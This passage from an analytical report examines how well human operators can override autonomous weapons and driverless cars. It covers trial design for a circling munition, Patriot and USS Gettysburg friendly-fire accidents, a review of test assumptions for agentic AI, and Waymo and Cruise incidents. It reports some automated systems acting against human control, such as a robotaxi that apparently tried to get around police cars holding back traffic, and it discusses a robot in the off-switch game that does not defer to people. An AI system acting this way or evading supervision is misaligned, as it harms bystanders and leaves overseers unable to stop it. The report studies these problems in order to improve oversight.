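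Next, testers plant errors without telling the crew when to expect them. On a range, this could mean parking a vehicle with ambulance markings among army trucks and making the planner select it. The munition would carry no explosive and could dive towards an imaginary ground level high in the air, where a late abort harms nobody. The Guardrails flights used a similar idea, setting the altitude floor thousands of feet above the ground. A separate safety officer would still need a way to end the flight, but that stop should not count as a successful override by the operator.

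Testers should also degrade the radio link in some trials, for example by adding delays, dropping part of the video, or cutting the link in short bursts as a jammer would. They should also run attacks in which the operator does nothing, to check how the weapon behaves. The crews should be the people who will use the weapon, with their usual number of munitions and normal duties, because practice and expectation can change the results considerably, as the experiments on drivers and cadets showed.

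The munition and the console should record when the box appeared, when the operator pressed the control, when the command arrived and when the aircraft began to turn. Testers could then tell whether a late abort was due to the operator or the radio. The report should list missed and needless overrides separately.

Such a trial would be expensive. Two levels of link quality, two workloads and two ranges of warning time make eight combinations, each requiring about 320 planted mistakes by the earlier estimate. With two mistakes per session, testers would need about 1,280 sessions.

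Few programmes could afford that many live flights, so most of the sessions would have to be in simulators. Testers would then need a smaller set of live trials to check that crews respond in the air as they do in the simulator. If the two sets of results differed, the simulator results could not support a claim about the real weapon. Hobbs and colleagues planned a similar mix for Have Leash, in which the lead aircraft could be a real jet, a simulator with a person in it, or computer-generated.

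### What the guidance asks for

Much of this design is compatible with the Department of Defense's guidebook, issued in September 2025. The guidebook advises testers to evaluate systems with and without human involvement, including cases where a person should intervene but does not, and to test the transitions between levels of human control. It also recommends interfaces that let testers inject faults and take manual control, and tests of failures such as slow or broken networks.

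The guidebook warns that in missile defence, a person placed in the system to exercise judgement may not do so, because there is too little time to respond or because the operator trusts the machine blindly. It also says that questionnaires are not enough to evaluate how people work with autonomous systems, and that measures of this teamwork are not yet comprehensive or mature. The Pentagon's AI office has a separate framework for testing how well people and a system work together, known as human-systems integration, and measures of missed and needless overrides would fit there.

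The guidebook does not favour fixed numbers in policy. It cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. This is a serious objection to a pass mark for overrides. A manufacturer that has to show a 95% success rate could lobby for easy test scenes or train its crews on the planted errors. But an independent team could choose the scenes and keep them secret, and reviewers could set a different mark for each weapon. Having no mark would remove the target, but it would also leave reviewers without an agreed result that would make them reject the weapon.

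ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It addresses whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during it. These topics correspond closely to the steps of the override chain. However, the specification is a general framework for all kinds of organisations, so weapon testers would have to add their own time limits and success rates.

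### A review of 240 test practices

Richard and colleagues published their review in August 2026, two months after the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and present options to commanders. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that agentic AI weakens. They define agentic AI as systems that pursue goals over many steps, use tools and may keep a memory.

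| What test methods assume | Why agentic AI weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample them | The system builds its own sequences of actions |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The system chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools and agents can join after the test |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference alters every later step |
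| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without an update |
| The objective stays the same | The system reorders or reinterprets its goals |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send each other outputs that nobody specified |
| A person can act as a control | The system may be too fast or too opaque to supervise |

For the first seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues set out ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, such as trusting an agent only for a limited role. They do not assess the eighth, which they call supervisability. It concerns the operator and the system together, so the evidence has to come from experiments on people, which their collection of test practices does not include. They add that testers must establish how well a system performs before anyone can judge whether an operator relies on it too much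 or too little.

Both reasons are sound, and Richard and colleagues name supervisability as a priority for future research. The omission still matters because the legal definitions and official assurances about human control depend on this assumption more than on any of the others. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, an officer approves a stream of proposals to move military units. The approval rate rises both as the system improves and as approval becomes a habit. The rate alone does not show which is the cause, so the paper recommends recording when operators reject a proposal and why.

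The review covers only public documents, and its conclusions about agentic AI come mainly from reasoning, without new tests. It also excludes classical machine learning, so it may not cover a munition with a frozen planner and no memory. Such a munition would avoid some of the problems in the table, including the one about memory, but its operator could still have too little time to intervene.

When testers cannot produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test results expire and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the munition, an override result could expire when the manufacturer retrains the planner or changes the display, or when a commander assigns more munitions to each operator. Assigning more munitions requires no new software, so an inspector who checked only the version number would miss that change.

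## What the records of fielded weapons and driverless cars show

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In both accidents, people had the authority and the controls to prevent the launch, but nobody used them in time. Official inquiries and a later Army study explain why.

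### What Patriot does if the crew do nothing

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Switching from the first mode to the second therefore makes Patriot an operator-supervised weapon. An operator can also abort a missile already in flight.

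Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but there were no accidents, and the Army ended the war confident in the automatic mode.

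Hawley's main criticism of the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing. It gives operators few points where they can question or adjust part of an engagement while the software handles the rest.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew challenged it through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft reply automatically to a coded signal. They received no reply and launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

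The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault, and the crew had no cockpit warning of the failure. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

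The crew's check of the software's conclusion was not independent. Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew challenged the aircraft and heard nothing, they learned little that the software had not already used. A call from headquarters about returning aircraft would have been new evidence, as would better knowledge of the enemy. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

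Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army, gives less than ten seconds, the same figure that Americans for Responsible Innovation uses to argue for a five-second minimum. The British board put it at about one minute. The board's figure is more reliable because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions ten seconds only in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, without explaining the figure. Both could be true if they measure different things, since a crew trained to fire early might have used only ten seconds of an available minute.

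The Times also gives 60 seconds, but it was reporting the board's findings, so it does not confirm them independently. It says the jet was about 16 miles away, or one minute's flying time. Covering that distance in a minute would require a speed of about 960 miles per hour, well above the speed of sound, which is implausible for an aircraft coming in to land.

The Patriot crew had a minute available, so the problem was a lack of information, not a late button press. They could have used the minute to ask for the missing information over the relay.

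It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The board describes a crew who decided to launch, and it uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters. Hawley writes that commanders changed their procedures after the accident so that Patriot could "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that the battery had been using it. The mode affects what would have saved the Tornado. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore probably have saved it by doing nothing if the launch needed their approval, but they would have had to stop Patriot if it was about to fire by itself.

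*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The investigators found no negligence.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This setting acted as a simple release gate, because no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

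In early April 2003 the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the order led the first available launcher to fire at once. The Patriot missile switched on its seeker near the target's expected position, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

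The gate worked mechanically but did not protect the pilot, because the command that opened it sounded like an order to prepare. Designers of release gates can avoid this by requiring a separate command that means only "fire" and by showing the person who gives it which mode each launcher is in.

The accounts of this accident also conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's later version, the track they saw matched no real object, and the jet happened to be in the way. An operator trying to override the system would have had to recognise an aircraft in the first version and a radar fault in the second, and training for one might not help with the other.

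The table lists the people who could have prevented each death.

| Who | What they could have done | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado: battery crew | Wait, or halt the engagement | Their training was to fire early and trust the system |
| Tornado: battalion headquarters | Warn the crew about returning aircraft | It had no direct link to the battery |
| F/A-18: tactical director, before launch | Leave the launchers on standby | The officer did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" |
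| F/A-18: battery crews | Halt the engagement | They also believed the track was a missile |
| F/A-18: tactical director, after launch | Abort the missile in flight | The officer probably still believed the target was real |

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile, judging that the evidence available at the time was sufficient to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at a friendly jet. In an MIT thesis reanalysing the Tornado accident, McCarthy lists a way for operators to terminate an engagement after launch as a basic safety requirement. Patriot had an abort control, but such a control is of little use when the crew believe the missile is heading for the right target.

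### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. Some accounts mention a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

Eleven events are too few to give a reliable rate. With two mistakes in 11, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to about 52%. The 18% figure is good evidence that Patriot had a serious problem in that war, but it is too uncertain to predict the error rate in the next one.

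The number of mistakes looks very different beside the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties. Two errors in 41,000 is about one in 20,000, so Patriot was right about roughly 99.995% of friendly flights. It still chose two friendly aircraft among its 11 targets, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. (Many flights never came near a battery and others passed several, so the true error rate per encounter is unknown.)

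A test could easily miss a fault that rare. By the earlier formula for a run of successes, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in 20,000. The software may have looked almost perfect to its developers, and a crew could work for years without seeing it fail.

### Why nobody used the override

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley starts his answer with events from decades before the accidents.

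Patriot's developers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers looked for technical fixes but did not fully solve the problem, and neither the crews' training nor their procedures included the warnings about it. The Army assumed, without ever testing it, that operators would catch the errors.

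Training made it less likely that they would. Crews practised set drills, and the Army judged them on their performance. Its personnel system also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, which the experiments on cadets and volunteers also measured. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

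In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about the same problems. He recalls that a senior technical specialist on the investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But he writes that specialists in human performance are good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur and poor at predicting how many there will be or when.

But two accidents cannot prove a causal chain that took 20 years to develop, and the crews in the nine engagements of real missiles had the same training and trust in the system. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no missile caused damage or deaths. A more hesitant crew might have let one through. Hawley accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires a high degree of automation, and that operators who trust it too little can also cause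 failures. His account best explains why crews could not tell when to trust the system.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair IFF, set up protected corridors for returning aircraft and connect air-defence units better. Those measures would leave operators with fewer mistakes to catch.

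Hawley had recommended much the same, but he doubts that more control is enough. The Army added oversight of firing decisions, and it began teaching crews to question the system's labels and rehearsing incidents like those of 2003 with them. It also tried moving the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger command centre. But mistakes like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of upgraded software, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that they still happened in tests when events departed from the script. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, keeping crews in the job long enough to become experts would help much more than adding an abort button.

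### The Gettysburg and the F-15s over Kuwait

Navies and air forces also shoot down their own aircraft when a person decides to fire. Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected. The second missed another by one or two aircraft lengths.

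The captain of the USS Gettysburg decided to fire, and Navy investigators found the decision wrong given all the information available to him. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty, though the sailors on watch did not know it, and that its data link with other units had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with drones and missiles that night, and the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

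People then tried to stop the shooting and failed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. In the override chain, somebody noticed and understood the mistake, but the decision to halt did not come in time, and nobody acted on the messages.

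U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. Requiring a human decision does little good if nobody questions a bad decision. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system's faults.

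On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the US war with Iran. All six aviators survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not name a weapon. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said a Patriot missile was generally accepted as the cause.

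Later evidence suggests that a pilot caused the shootdowns. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined unconfirmed videos that seem to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 attacking at close range, probably with heat-seeking missiles. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that such a missile launches when the pilot pulls the trigger, and found it very hard to believe that anyone could do this three times by accident. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The reason for the pilot's mistake remains unclear, as does the role of ground controllers or identification equipment.

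The next table separates what the equipment did from what people decided.

| Case | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Labelled the jet a missile | Launched, according to the British board |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a false missile, then fired automatically | Brought the launchers to ready and did not abort |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Failed to identify the jets reliably | The captain decided to fire |
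| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | A Kuwaiti pilot apparently fired |

Only the 2003 F/A-18 case clearly involved a machine that fired without a person choosing the moment. Requiring human approval could have prevented that launch if the person had spotted the error, but a person approved the mistake in at least one of the other cases.

### What carries over to learned planners

None of these weapons used a learned planner. Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria, so the British board could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. After a similar accident with the circling munition, investigators might find no written criteria to examine. Engineers could also tighten one of Patriot's criteria and predict much of the effect, which is rarely possible when retraining a learned planner.

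Patriot's error rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a learned planner would choose the wrong target. The lessons about people apply better to learned systems, because a crew sees a label on a screen whether written rules or a trained network produced it. An operator who confirms the munition's target on the same blurred video that its planner used is in the same position as the crew who repeated Patriot's IFF check. Crews will also learn to trust a planner that almost never errs, as they did with Patriot. A crew can misunderstand which mode a weapon is in, however its software was made.

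Patriot crews could have learned about the system's known faults from their manuals and training. The manufacturer of a learned planner may not know its faults, which makes Hawley's advice to train crews on difficult cases harder to follow. Somebody has to find those cases first, for example with the simulator search described in the section on trials.

### Who can stop a driverless car

Driverless taxis provide a much larger record of learned software in daily use. Waymo, the biggest American operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Nobody sits at the wheel, but remote staff can help when a car gets into difficulty.

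SAE International, an engineering body that publishes standard terms for automated driving, distinguishes remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time, from remote assistants, who give information or advice while the car's software keeps driving. Waymo described its staff as assistants in a 2024 post on what it calls "fleet response". When the software can't interpret a scene with confidence, it can send a question to a worker, who may answer it, mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The software uses the reply as an input and controls the car throughout.

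By that description, the staff advise the car but do not drive it. They may or may not also be able to order a moving car to stop, so a regulator would need to ask about that separately.

A remote brake would in any case be too slow for sudden hazards, so the car has to stop itself. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres a second. If a remote worker took 5.4 seconds for the whole override chain, the typical time for the munition's operator, the car would travel about 157 metres before it began to brake.

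A driverless car that asks staff a question and gets no answer is usually delayed. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that many of them had asked staff for confirmation at the same time. The requests formed a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. This is the queue calculated earlier for an operator with several munitions, except that each car stood still until it got an answer. When this kind of request goes unanswered, the car waits, much as a weapon that needs approval does.

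A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop or pull over, but this can injure people. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers had designed this manoeuvre as the safe response, but it injured her further, and remote staff had only seconds to prevent it.

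### The Waymo freeway closures

The fallback is harder on freeways because a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several cars had driven into a section closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country.

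Officers had used the patrol cars to order traffic to stop and wait, and any driver could see that. The driverless car's software apparently treated the patrol cars as an obstacle to pass. A passenger or remote worker might have understood the scene immediately, but could have helped only if they also had a way to stop the car.

The lesson of these events depends on whether the cars requested help before entering the closure. If they did not, an assistance system that only responds to the car's requests could not have prevented the entry, because the software, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game, had no reason to wait for a person. If they did, and staff approved a bad path, the failure lies in the staff's view of the scene, their training or their workload. Investigators could distinguish the two cases using the messages between the cars and the staff and the times each was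 sent and answered.

California's order was also an override, but it applied to a whole fleet and came after the event. Similarly, after the F/A-18 accident in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Such an order is crude, but it does not depend on anyone's reaction time, and it prevents repeat accidents while engineers look for the cause.

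A Waymo car that stays off the freeway takes a slower route, whereas a Patriot battery that holds its fire may let a ballistic missile through. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get an outside controller's approval. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction on Patriot did no visible harm.

A moving car has no option that is always safe, because stopping, continuing and pulling over can each hurt someone. The circling munition can usually avoid harming the people below by keeping its warhead unarmed and turning away. Designers can therefore make refusal the default in an attacking weapon more easily than they can make stopping the default in a car. Defence against an incoming attack is the exception, because the people under the missile may die if the weapon does nothing. Patriot's automatic mode exists for that case, and the accidents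 happened when crews used it with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

### Overrides that leave no trace

Accident records are created only after an accident, so they omit most of what an inspector needs to calculate an override success probability. Suppose that Patriot crews in 2003 faced ten mistaken engagements and stopped eight. The public record would contain the same two accidents as if they had faced two and stopped neither, but their success rate would be 80% instead of zero. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet and did not fire on it. If someone on board stopped that engagement, it is a rare documented success and deserves as much study as the two launches.

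Overrides that were needed but never attempted are even harder to find. If an operator approves an attack on the wrong truck and nobody visits the site, the log shows a normal engagement with no intervention. Civilian records have had the same gap. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", meaning each time the software gave up control or the test driver took over. If the driver failed to notice a mistake and did not take over, there was no disengagement to report, so a low total could mean good software or an inattentive driver.

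Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, as Fortune reports it, found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. This figure measures the cars' driving, so it does not supply the missing evidence about the remote staff's corrections. The cars that entered the closed freeway hit nobody, so a count of injury crashes would not include them.

Governments also withhold parts of the record or change the terms used in it. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy removed names and many conclusions from the Gettysburg investigation before releasing it. In December 2026 an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon then announced it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.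 Researchers who search only for the old term will miss later cases.

Reviewers can find some of the cases where an operator should have intervened but didn't by checking ordinary decisions as well as accidents. They would pick engagements or remote-assistance requests at random from the logs, look at what the operator saw, and judge whether a competent person should have intervened. If one decision in a thousand needed an override that nobody attempted, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The logs would have to record what the operator saw as well as the commands. Otherwise, reviewers couldn't tell whether the operator missed an error or reasonably let the machine continue.
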